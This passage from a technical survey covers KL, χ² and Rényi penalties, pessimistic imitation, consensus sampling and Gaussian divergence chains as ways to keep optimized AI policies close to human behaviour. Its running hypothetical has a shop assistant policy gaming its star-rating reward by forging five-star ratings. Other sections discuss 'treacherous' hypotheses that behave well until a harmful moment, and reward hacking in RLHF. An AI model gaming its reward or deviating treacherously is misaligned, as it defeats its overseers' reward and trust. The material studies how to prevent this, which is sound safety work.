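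The only divergence in the χPO bound is T's. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the largest divergence among all the candidate policies, because an error in the reward might favor any of them. The proof for χPO avoids that dependence by using the penalty to offset the error. Let x = √(1 + χ²(π‖β)). The reward model can overstate π's reward by about εx, while the penalty subtracts about λx²/2. The difference is never more than ε²/(2λ), however far π moves from β. A smaller λ makes this term larger but lets the policy move further toward T, and the theorem balances the two effects.

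The best λ depends on 1 + χ²(T‖β), which the developers may not know. If they set λ in proportion to 1/√n without knowing it, the guarantee still holds for every T at once, but the shortfall grows with 1 + χ²(T‖β) instead of its square root.

#### An example with four responses

The paper illustrates the difference with a reference model that has four possible responses. Half the time it gives a safe response, which earns 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one earns 1 while the other earns 0. The fourth response takes up the remaining probability and also earns 0. With n comparisons, there is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears. In that case, the data can't be used to tell which of the two is good, and the fitted reward model may assign the higher reward to the wrong one.

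With n = 10,000, λ = 0.05 and a KL penalty, the policy puts 69 percent of its probability on the worthless response estimated to be best. The safe response falls from 50 to 31 percent, although the comparisons gave no reason to lower it. This resembles a known behavior of DPO, which sometimes makes both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data less likely. With the mixed penalty, the worthless response gets 0.05 percent and the safe one gets nearly all the rest.

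A well-chosen KL penalty does better than this. At λ = 0.11, the KL policy earns about 0.01 less than the safe response, while the policy with the best mixed penalty earns about 0.0003 less. The four-response example therefore shows only that weak KL penalties can fail. In a more elaborate construction in the paper, DPO fails at every value of λ. A popular fix, which adds ordinary imitation of the reference model's responses to the DPO objective, also fails there.

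#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee concerns average reward and assumes that human comparisons reveal the reward that matters. The guarantee would help in the shop if people judged replies by whether the staff had handled them honestly. H would almost never appear among the comparisons, and the penalty would stop the policy from acting on a poorly supported estimate of H's value. If the reward is the star rating itself, H really earns 1, so there is no error to guard against. The ratio limit would still keep H rare, but that wouldn't follow from the theorem about reward.

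Without the Bradley–Terry model, human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that in this setting no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the divergence of the policy to match. A version of χPO that repeatedly trains against itself has a weaker guarantee, which requires the data to cover more than that one policy.

This penalty is hard to use with long responses because the ratio z compares the probabilities of whole responses. A limit of 21 allows a log ratio of only 3 nats for the entire text, or 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens. That is about an eighth of the average drift that *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* measured under DPO. Allowing a log ratio of 21 nats would require a λ of less than one in a billion. A single penalty on complete responses therefore can't allow large changes in style while strictly limiting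 rare actions.

### Taylor's Rényi penalty

Jessica Taylor had proposed a whole family of such penalties soon after the paper on quantilizers, writing as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. The agent maximizes

average score − γ · D_α(π‖β)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 1 this is the ordinary KL-penalized objective. At α = ∞ its solution is a quantilizer, whose fraction q depends on γ, the scores and β. The orders in between interpolate between the two. If β imitates a person, the agent should then pursue a high score in a somewhat human way.

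A commenter on the post, orthonormal, considered orders below 1. At order 0, an agent can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring action and spread the rest over all the actions β takes, with almost no penalty. This agrees with the coin example of Esposito and colleagues, so only penalties of order 1 and above restrain the agent much.

Taylor's penalty at order 2 is γ · log(1 + χ²), whereas χPO penalizes χ² itself. The two are equivalent as hard limits, since a limit on either one fixes a limit on the other, but they behave very differently as penalties. Always taking H in the shop gives a divergence of 13.8 nats at every order, so with γ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69 and the agent is left with 0.31, slightly more than the 0.30 it would earn from honest replies. The best policy under Taylor's objective at order 2 therefore takes H every time, while a χ² penalty of the same strength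 would subtract about 25,000. If γ rises to just above 0.0507, the best policy takes H only about eight times in a million. Taylor's penalty at infinite order has the same threshold. A developer who wants the protection of a higher order should therefore limit the divergence or penalize χ² directly, instead of penalizing its logarithm.

Taylor suggested estimating the penalty from samples of π, which requires the agent to compute π(a) and β(a). At infinite order, the estimate is the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/β(a) in the sample. Rare actions are often absent from the sample. If π takes H once in a thousand conversations, a batch of 100 samples includes H less than 10 percent of the time, and otherwise the estimate does not account for H.

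#### The Sudoku objection

Taylor also described a case where no order works well. Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system can't solve them the way the person does. An imitator of the person will fill in the grid plausibly but usually get it wrong. At infinite order, the agent is close to a quantilizer of this imitator, so it rarely solves the puzzle unless γ is very low. At a finite order, it may solve the puzzle, but perhaps by giving certain ways of filling in the grid much more probability than the imitator does, and then nothing ensures that it solves the puzzle in a human way.

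The problem is more severe when the imitator is weaker. Suppose a puzzle has 50 blank cells and the imitator fills each correctly with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones are right. It then solves the puzzle about once in 194 attempts. Solving it every time requires 1 + χ² = 194, and a limit at that level would keep the probability of an action like H to at most 1.4 percent. If the imitator's probability of filling each cell correctly is only 0.75, it solves the puzzle about 6 times in 10 million, which is less often than it takes H. Any limit on divergence from β loose enough to allow reliable solutions would then also allow H every time.

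The person in this example solves the puzzle easily, so the obstacle is the imitator's error, not the person's reluctance. A penalty that measures distance from β doesn't distinguish between actions that people avoid and actions that people take but the imitator can't reproduce. Taylor thought that something like "meeting halfway" might be necessary, in which the demonstrators also adapt their behavior to what the system can imitate.

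## An imitator that never overstates the human's probabilities

An imitator trained with log loss can still overstate the probability of actions that people rarely or never take. It can avoid this error if it is allowed to reserve some probability for letting a person decide instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a Bayesian imitator that works this way. Under the paper's assumptions, it never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. A KL penalty toward this imitator then restrains the optimizer at least as much as a KL penalty toward the humans would.

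### The lowest probability among plausible hypotheses

Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, this one has a list of hypotheses ν about the humans and a posterior weight for each. At every decision it takes three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The developers choose α, which is a small positive number.
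2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, so that β(a) = min ν(a).
3. Ask a person to choose the action with the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ β(a).

The leftover probability is positive whenever the kept hypotheses disagree. Only the person's choices update the weights. The idea of taking a minimum comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes a reinforcement learner that plans for the worst of its plausible models of the world.

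Suppose the shop receives its first complaint about a new product, and three hypotheses about the staff remain. Under hypothesis C, the staff will fill in the rating form.

| | Weight | Refund | Replacement | H | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis C | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.000001 | never |
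| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.01 | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 10⁻⁷ | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitator discards C at α = 0.01 and keeps it at α = 10⁻⁷. In both cases H gets probability zero, because A and B both assign it zero. The only effect of keeping C is that the imitator asks for help. If the staff then do anything other than H, that permanently eliminates C.

Distinguishing A from B takes longer. If A is true, each answer from the staff favors it by 0.08 nats on average, so the imitator needs about 50 requests to discard B at α = 0.01 and about 190 at α = 10⁻⁷.

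### Why the second link costs nothing

KL(π‖τ) equals KL(π‖β) plus the average under π of log(β/τ). If β(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action after every history, the logarithm is never positive, and therefore

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β)

If π takes an action to which β gives probability zero, the inequality still holds because its right side is infinite. This is Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues, who sum up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". The same one-sided bound means that D_∞(β‖τ) is at most zero, so the max-divergence case of the weak triangle inequality gives the same result for Rényi divergences of higher order.

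In the shop, when the reference was an ordinary Bayesian imitator, a KL budget of 13.9 nats was enough to make H certain after the new product appeared. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, no finite budget allows H at all. But the guarantee is only as strong as one from a KL budget measured against the humans themselves. If the staff insult one customer in 10,000 and the imitator has learned this rate exactly, 9.2 nats are enough for the optimized policy to insult every customer.

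#### The price of always acting

The probabilities β(a) can't all be at most τ(a) and still add up to 1 unless β equals τ. The shortfall has a price for an optimizer that never asks for help. Rescaling β so that it adds up to 1 shows that any policy that always acts has

KL(π‖β) ≥ log( 1/(1 − θ) )

With α = 0.01 in the example, this minimum is 0.22 nats for one reply. The rescaled policy is only 0.013 nats from the staff if A is true, so most of the 0.22 nats comes from the imitator's uncertainty. Twenty such replies would use 4.5 nats before any optimization for reward. When θ = 1, every policy that acts has infinite divergence.

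Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimized policy refuse to act. The theorem still holds because β(a) ≤ τ(a) makes each term of KL(π‖β) at least as large as the matching term of KL(π‖τ). Developers can give interrupted episodes a utility of zero, which encourages the policy to act whenever its budget permits. Ideally, the policy would ask a person whenever it doesn't act, which is much easier to arrange when it is handling a queue of complaints than when it is steering a vehicle.

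### Keeping the true hypothesis

The bound β ≤ τ requires that the true policy τ be among the hypotheses and never be dropped. If τ starts with weight w, the probability that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w. To limit the chance of dropping it to δ, developers need α < δ · w.

The proof follows the reciprocal of τ's weight. Let M(a) be the ordinary Bayesian mixture's probability for a. If the humans choose a, Bayes' rule changes the weight from w to w · τ(a)/M(a). The average of the new reciprocal under τ is

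Σ τ(a) · M(a) / ( w · τ(a) ) ≤ 1/w

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average, so by a standard theorem, the chance that it ever climbs from 1/w to 1/α is at most α/w. The imitator keeps τ as long as the weight stays above α, because the combined weight in the ranking rule can't exceed 1.

If A is true in the example, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1.7 percent with α = 0.01 and about 2 in 10 million with α = 10⁻⁷. This matters for H because the theorem gives no protection once τ has dropped out. To keep the chance of that at or below one in a million, a developer needs α to be at most one millionth of w.

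Nobody knows w in practice. If the true policy took 100 bits to describe under a prior that favors short programs, w would be about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be even smaller. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance on estimating w. They also acknowledge that in many contexts no computational model will match a real person exactly, and suggest that a good approximation might be enough.

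The composition proof gives this some support, because it still works when any kept hypothesis replaces τ. If one hypothesis stays on the list and assigns H a probability of one in a billion, a budget of 0.1 nats limits π(H) to about 1 percent, even if every hypothesis is wrong about the staff. However, a false hypothesis is not guaranteed to stay on the list.

### Requests over a long deployment

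An imitator that always asked for help would satisfy β ≤ τ trivially, so the result is useful only if requests become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, on average,

Σ θ³ ≤ S, where S = k · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over an unlimited future, and k is the number of possible actions. The cube arises because disagreement among kept hypotheses implies prediction errors, and the total squared error on observed human actions is finite. The imitator observes a human action only with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

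A finite sum forces θ toward zero, but it allows infinitely many requests. If θ were 1/√t at the t-th complaint, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the staff would still answer about 2,000 requests in the first million complaints and 63,000 in the first billion. In general, the number of requests up to time t is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so making the deployment a thousand times longer raises this bound at most a hundredfold. The theorem gives no date after which requests stop, and a new product can bring them back after years without any.

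S is enormous for realistic values. With 100 possible replies, w = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, it is 2.4 × 10²¹, so the bound allows a request at every complaint the shop will ever receive. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and suspect that better bounds exist. They suggest starting with a run of human demonstrations to raise the weight of τ. If that raised w to one half and α were 0.005, S would fall to 48 billion.

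#### From imitator to human

The second long-run guarantee bounds a KL divergence with the imitator as its first argument, which log loss cannot do. It compares the whole course of events under the imitator, help included, with events under the humans alone. The imitator takes action a itself with probability β(a), or asks and gets it from a person with probability θ · τ(a). Hence

total probability of a = β(a) + θ · τ(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · τ(a)

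The log ratio at each step is at most log(1 + θ), which is at most θ. Summing this over the steps and using the bound on requests gives a divergence of at most about S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), provided that τ stays on the list. The proof also requires customers and staff to behave the same way whether the imitator or a person chose the earlier actions. Telling customers that software wrote a reply could violate this assumption.

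The divergence per action therefore goes to zero, but the total may grow without limit. The total doesn't matter for an event that humans never bring about, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number of factors (1 + θ) leaves it at zero. Protection is much weaker for events that humans do bring about, but only rarely. Even with S at 48 billion, the paper's bound for such events over 1,000 actions is uninformative unless the humans' probability of bringing them about is below e^(−363,000).

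The method performed far better in a small test than its worst-case bound suggests. A simulated travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients by sending each client four yes-or-no features, each "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gave about half a million hypotheses. A client would quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. If the hypotheses began with equal weights, S was about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The worst-case bound can therefore be extremely pessimistic, though the test included the true policy among the hypotheses by design and the hypotheses were simple enough to enumerate.

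### How many bad hypotheses there are

In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the method, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the number of requests. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and N decisions to make. At each decision, a different false hypothesis is wrong about which action is safe, and each answer eliminates at most a few false hypotheses. The imitator then has to ask every time, so the number of requests grows as 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

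Cohen replied that the paper's own bound was even worse, but that the example was unrealistic. Most false hypotheses will mispredict ordinary behavior early on, and each answer then eliminates a large share of them, so the number of requests would grow only as log(1/w) during this phase. After that, the weight of the true hypothesis matters relative to the weight of "treacherous" ones, which predict people perfectly until a moment when an error would do great harm.

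Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that makes this precise for two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. Suppose the treacherous hypotheses have total prior weight at most ε and the true one has at least w. The imitator acts if the hypotheses favoring one action outweigh the others by more than ε, since the treacherous ones can't have made the difference. It also acts if all remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the human. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each answer eliminates about half of it. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The imitator makes about log(1/ε) + ε/w requests in total. If w were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε ten times as large, it would need roughly 1,000 requests instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

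The remaining disagreement was about the ratio ε/w. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since he wouldn't be surprised if a trillion-bit model needed 100 extra bits to be honest. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous one must work out what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano answered that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. Neither argument settles the ratio for any real system. But a large ratio would mainly make the method less useful, since the bound β ≤ τ depends only on keeping τ.

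### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the truth and a posterior that a computer can calculate or approximate. They also prove that some restriction on the human's policy is necessary. Without such a restriction, an agent that asks for help at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the human would always avoid one. The result does not apply to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda because they assume a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

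Plaut and colleagues assume instead that an action a person chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Their agent needs no posterior, because it measures how far the current situation is from those where it has already asked for help. If the human's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole deployment goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

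*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this approach to reward. Its agent starts with no knowledge and can't undo its mistakes, yet its average reward approaches the human's. The bound on its total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, with n = 10, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls by only about half over a million steps.

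Neither method supplies the bound β ≤ τ, so developers can't use either as a reference policy with the composition theorem. Both methods also rely on a suitable notion of similarity. For example, the first complaint about a new product may look much like earlier complaints but call for a different reply.

### Minimums over several real models

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version of the pessimistic imitator and could not test it with a language model. No tractable version seems to have been published since. The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives each token. But models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

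Standard networks give every token a positive probability, so the minimum over an ensemble is also positive, and β(H) ≤ τ(H) fails whenever τ(H) = 0. An ensemble may still help. If one member gives H a probability of 10⁻¹² and the rest give it 10⁻⁶, making H certain takes 27.6 nats of divergence, compared with 13.8 without that member.

The number of requests for help could be prohibitive for long texts. If θ is 1 percent at each token, 95 percent of 300-token replies will need help at least once. If θ is 0.1 percent, 26 percent will.

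Consensus sampling may be the closest method that developers can run today. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a sampler that picks one of k models at random and draws a complete response from it. The sampler accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, the sampler abstains. For any set of unsafe responses, its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

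With s = 1 and R = 1, the sampler returns each response with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. If one of the models matches the humans exactly, the output never overstates their probabilities. With R rounds, it overstates them by at most a factor of R, so the divergence bounds can still be chained by adding log R, which is 1.4 nats for R = 4.

Kalai and colleagues tested the sampler on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in every image. With s = 2, the sampler returned no images with hidden numbers across 30 prompts. It abstained 37 percent of the time with one round and never with four. This was an easy test because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. With s = 1, the sampler would have abstained almost every time, since the third source gave probability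 zero to everything but its own images.

A bad hypothesis can likewise force the pessimistic imitator to ask for help, but the answers gradually eliminate that hypothesis. Consensus sampling has no such feedback. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with response length.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. The variant tracks how often the sampler accepts each model's responses and excludes models that appear unsafe. It is more convenient but loses the one-sided bound, because the probabilities of a sampler that always answers add up to 1.

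### A ceiling on capability

The bound β ≤ τ also applies to good ideas. A solution that people rarely find takes a large budget to produce reliably, and one that no person would produce has probability zero, just like H. Cohen and colleagues say their method offers a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best performance possible.

An optimizer can still exceed the humans by consistently choosing the best of what they might do. But producing three replies in a row that match the staff's best 1 percent takes at least 13.8 nats. A budget that large would also allow the optimizer to do anything that people do once in a million episodes, if the imitator has accurately learned how often they do it.

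The reinforcement learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* doesn't have this ceiling. It can act on a pattern that no person has noticed if its plausible world models all predict a good result. The paper gives only informal arguments that the learner would significantly outperform its human mentor. Because the learner may act in ways that people never would, it can't serve as a reference policy with β ≤ τ.

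## Gaussian policies and repeated small updates

The pessimistic imitator makes divergences chain by never exceeding the humans' probabilities. Gaussian policies give robotics engineers a similar benefit. A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as forces and speeds. Its policy is commonly a neural network that maps the current state to the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), from which the software draws the next action. If τ, β and π are all Gaussian, a small KL(π‖β) and a small KL(β‖τ) guarantee a small KL(π‖τ), however many dimensions the action has.

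### The exact limit for two links

Suppose the shop's staff pack parcels with a remote-controlled arm, and the action is the force of its grip. For two Gaussians P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = ½ · ( x − 1 − log x ) + (difference in means)² / (2 · variance of Q),

where x is the variance of P divided by the variance of Q. Write w(Δ) for the ratio x above 1 at which the difference in width alone produces Δ nats. For example, w(0.01) is 1.21 and w(1) is 4.51.

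Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved the first inequality of this kind. For small divergences ε₁ and ε₂, it limits KL(π‖τ) to about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, then found the exact maximum. If KL(π‖β) = Δ₁ and KL(β‖τ) = Δ₂,

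KL(π‖τ) ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ½ · ( w(Δ₁) − 1 ) · ( w(Δ₂) − 1 )

For small divergences the right side is close to (√Δ₁ + √Δ₂)².

| Each link, nats | Limit from the 2021 inequality | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 138 | 8.1 |

The proof has three main steps:

1. Shift and stretch the space of actions until β has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. An invertible map like this leaves every KL divergence unchanged.
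2. Split each link's divergence into a part due to widths and a part due to means, and find the worst case for each part. Both worst cases can occur together, because the same direction serves for both.
3. Compare all possible splits. The total has no peak at a mixed split, so the maximum lies on the boundary, and it turns out to be where widths account for everything.

In the worst case, all three policies have the same mean and differ in only one direction, where π has w(Δ₁) times the variance of β, and β has w(Δ₂) times the variance of τ. The variance ratios multiply along the chain, so substituting x = w(Δ₁) · w(Δ₂) into the KL formula gives the bound. The 2021 inequality is looser because it in effect counts each link's full divergence twice, once for variances and once for means.

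Suppose a grip more than 4.75 standard deviations above the staff's average crushes the parcel, and call that event H. A Gaussian gives every range of forces some probability, so τ(H) isn't zero, but it is only about one in a million. Two links of 0.01 nats keep the arm safe, because even in the worst chain π crushes only about 45 parcels in a million. With two links of 1 nat, the chain is still valid, but in the worst case π crushes 15 percent of parcels.

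Log loss controls KL(τ‖β) instead of KL(β‖τ), but the order matters much less for Gaussians than in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the divergence between two Gaussians is a small ε in one order, it is at most about ε + 2ε^1.5 in the other. If KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β) are both 0.01, then KL(β‖τ) is at most 0.0115 and KL(π‖τ) at most 0.046. The order matters much more when the divergences are large. If both are 1 nat, KL(β‖τ) can be as high as 7.6 nats and KL(π‖τ) as high as 40.

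### Why a Gaussian can't add H on its own

The general counterexample needs an imitator that gives a little probability to H and otherwise copies the humans. A Gaussian has no parameter for adding that probability separately. To make very strong grips more likely, it has to shift its mean or widen, and either change also alters the probabilities of ordinary grips, which KL measures.

An imitator that is a mixture of two bell curves shows how much the shape matters. Suppose it copies the staff exactly except that, one time in a million, it draws a force from a second curve centered 40 standard deviations above the staff's average. KL(β‖τ) is then only 0.0008 nats. If the optimizer raises the second curve's share to 1 percent, KL(π‖β) is 0.08 nats, but KL(π‖τ) rises to 7.9 nats. For three Gaussians with the same KL(β‖τ) and KL(π‖β), KL(π‖τ) could not exceed about 0.10 nats. A single Gaussian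 that exceeded 40 standard deviations 1 percent of the time would have to diverge from β by about 120 nats.

The result therefore does not extend to mixtures of Gaussians, which some robot policies use to represent several distinct ways of acting. The original counterexample applies in full to these mixtures.

### Many links

The two-link formula extends to any number of Gaussian policies, since the worst case multiplies the variance ratios at every link. After k steps of ε nats each, the divergence between the last policy and the original is at most

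½ · ( w(ε)^k − 1 − k · log w(ε) )

While the total divergence is small, the square roots of the individual steps' divergences approximately add, so k steps with divergence ε each can produce a total of about k²ε. Once the total approaches 1 nat, this rule underestimates the possible divergence.

| Steps | Nats per step | k²ε | Exact maximum, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0106 |
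| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | more than 100 million |

The last figure describes a policy that widens at every step until its actions are nearly random. Developers can rule this out by fixing the standard deviation. The square root of KL is then proportional to the distance between means. This distance obeys the ordinary triangle inequality, so the maximum KL after k steps of ε each is exactly k²ε, however large ε is.

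#### Recovering from bad updates

Xiao and colleagues apply their result to the method in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which limits the expected cost of unsafe events such as collisions. The method alternates between two steps. It first searches for the distribution over actions that gives the most reward while meeting that limit and staying within a KL distance ε₂ of the current policy. It then fits the policy network to that distribution, changing the policy by at most ε.

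If the fit is poor, the new policy may break the cost limit. When ε is below ε₂, the previous safe policy still lies within the next search region, so the search has at least one safe solution. For this to hold after two bad fits in a row, the divergence across both must stay below ε₂. The 2022 paper used the inequality of Zhang and colleagues, which gives 8ε for two small equal steps, and so required ε < ε₂/8. The exact maximum is about 4ε, which relaxes the requirement to roughly ε < ε₂/4. With ε₂ = 0.1, the full formula permits steps of 0.0226 nats, compared with 0.0125 under the older rule.

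Allowing for ten bad fits in a row would require ε to be about a hundredth of ε₂, which would make learning very slow. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that allowing for one or two is enough to handle mild errors in practice. In its simulated driving and navigation tasks, the method reached the same reward as other methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer accumulated violations, but this comparison doesn't test the guarantee for several steps.

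The guarantee also may not hold on average, because the method limits the average divergence over the states the robot visits, while the inequality applies to one Gaussian at a time. Suppose two links each average 0.01 nats, but all of that divergence falls in a state that makes up one in 10,000 of those visited. Each link is then 100 nats in that state, and the average for the whole chain can reach 2.1 nats instead of 0.043. For the Gaussian chain to hold, developers have to limit the divergence in every state. The limits then add up over an episode, so two links of 0.01 nats per action allow at most 8.6 nats over 200 actions.

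### Resetting the reference of a language model

Language model training can also use many small updates, each penalized only for its distance from a recent version of the model. The k² rule doesn't apply because token probabilities aren't Gaussian. If each update is solved exactly, k updates give the same policy as one update with penalty weight λ/k, because each update multiplies the policy by exp(R/λ) and rescales it.

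H is again the forged five-star rating. Over the shop's ten rounds with λ = 0.5, the divergence in each round gives little indication of how common H becomes.

| Round | π(H) | KL from previous round, nats | KL from β, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 6.9 |

The ten steps add up to 0.42 nats, but the final policy is 6.9 nats from the imitator. Ten Gaussian steps of the same sizes could reach at most 3.2 nats.

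Developers reset the reference because a fixed one eventually holds back learning. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs. They found that the KL term increasingly dominated the training loss and shrank the updates. When test scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer's state. One reset restored coding scores after a sharp drop. The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

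*Scaling Up RL* used a penalty weight of 0.0001. With rewards between 0 and 1, an exact optimizer at that weight would take H almost every time, even without a reset. The penalty's main purpose was to stabilize training and keep the model's answers varied, and reading it as a limit on rare actions would be a mistake.

A later recipe, *ARMOR* (2026), sets the reference to the best checkpoint so far. Performance deteriorated rapidly in tests that used the original base model as the reference instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting worked better in its experiments than lowering the penalty weight, although the two share an optimum when every round converges. The paper attributes this to the path training takes, which leads to regions where small changes to the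 model barely affect the reward and where the learned reward is more accurate. Resets may therefore reduce exploitation of reward errors even though they remove the limit on distance from β. This would not help in the shop, because the star rating really does reward H.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) warns that refreshing the reference changes what the reported KL means and weakens the tie to the base model. A developer who keeps a copy of the original imitator can avoid the ambiguity by measuring KL(π‖β) directly throughout training. The developer then doesn't need to chain bounds across rounds, but still has to account for the step from β to the humans.

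### When the cloned Gaussian is too narrow

A Gaussian imitator can also make the penalty far too strong. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks by log loss to predict both the mean and the variance of an expert's actions. Near the demonstrations, the predicted variance reflected how much the expert's actions varied. In states far from them, it collapsed toward zero, although no data there justified such a small variance.

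KL(π‖β) includes the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance of β. If the optimized policy's mean action is 0.5 away from the clone's, this term contributes 12.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient grows in the same proportion. Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the clone's means at a policy with 60 percent of the best performance and varying only its variance. Smaller variances made the penalty and gradients explode, and learning slowed or collapsed. Below 0.001, the numbers overflowed.

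Setting a minimum variance doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the policy toward the clone's poor guesses in unfamiliar states. The paper instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, several reference policies had identical means but different variances. Training with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, while training with variances from the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

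The remedy involves a safety trade-off. A wide reference lets the robot learn in unfamiliar states because it hardly restricts the robot there, while a narrow one restricts it severely, but to an action that perhaps no person endorsed. Neither satisfies the conditions for a useful chain, because minimizing log loss on the demonstrations doesn't make KL(τ‖β) small in states that the demonstrations never reach. If the clone's standard deviation is a tenth of the humans', that divergence is already 47 nats.

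### When human behavior is close to Gaussian

A Gaussian is a reasonable model when people aim for one action and miss by small amounts for many unrelated reasons, as with the force of a practiced grip. Its width should depend on the situation. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussians to 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot. The operators acted consistently when picking up the knot but much less so in the steps that required precision. Their method lets the robot's action differ from the average human action by up to a fixed multiple of the human standard deviation. In real-world trials, it reached a 90 percent success rate in at most half the time the best earlier method took.

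Zhao and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign that people are performing poorly and the robot should rely more on reward. But people may also vary because they have two good options. Suppose operators steer around an obstacle, half passing 1 meter to the left and half 1 meter to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters on each side. The Gaussian with the lowest log loss has its mean at the obstacle. A policy that samples from it passes within half a meter of the center 38 percent of the time, which the operators almost never do. KL(τ‖β) is 1.6 nats, and more data will not reduce it.

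The Gaussian assumption for H is also hardest to check in the tail, where it matters most. A few thousand recorded grips can show whether the middle of the distribution is bell-shaped, but they contain almost no information about forces that occur once in a million grips. An operator whose hand slips once in 100,000 grips may look Gaussian in such a sample and still crush ten times as many parcels as the fitted curve predicts.
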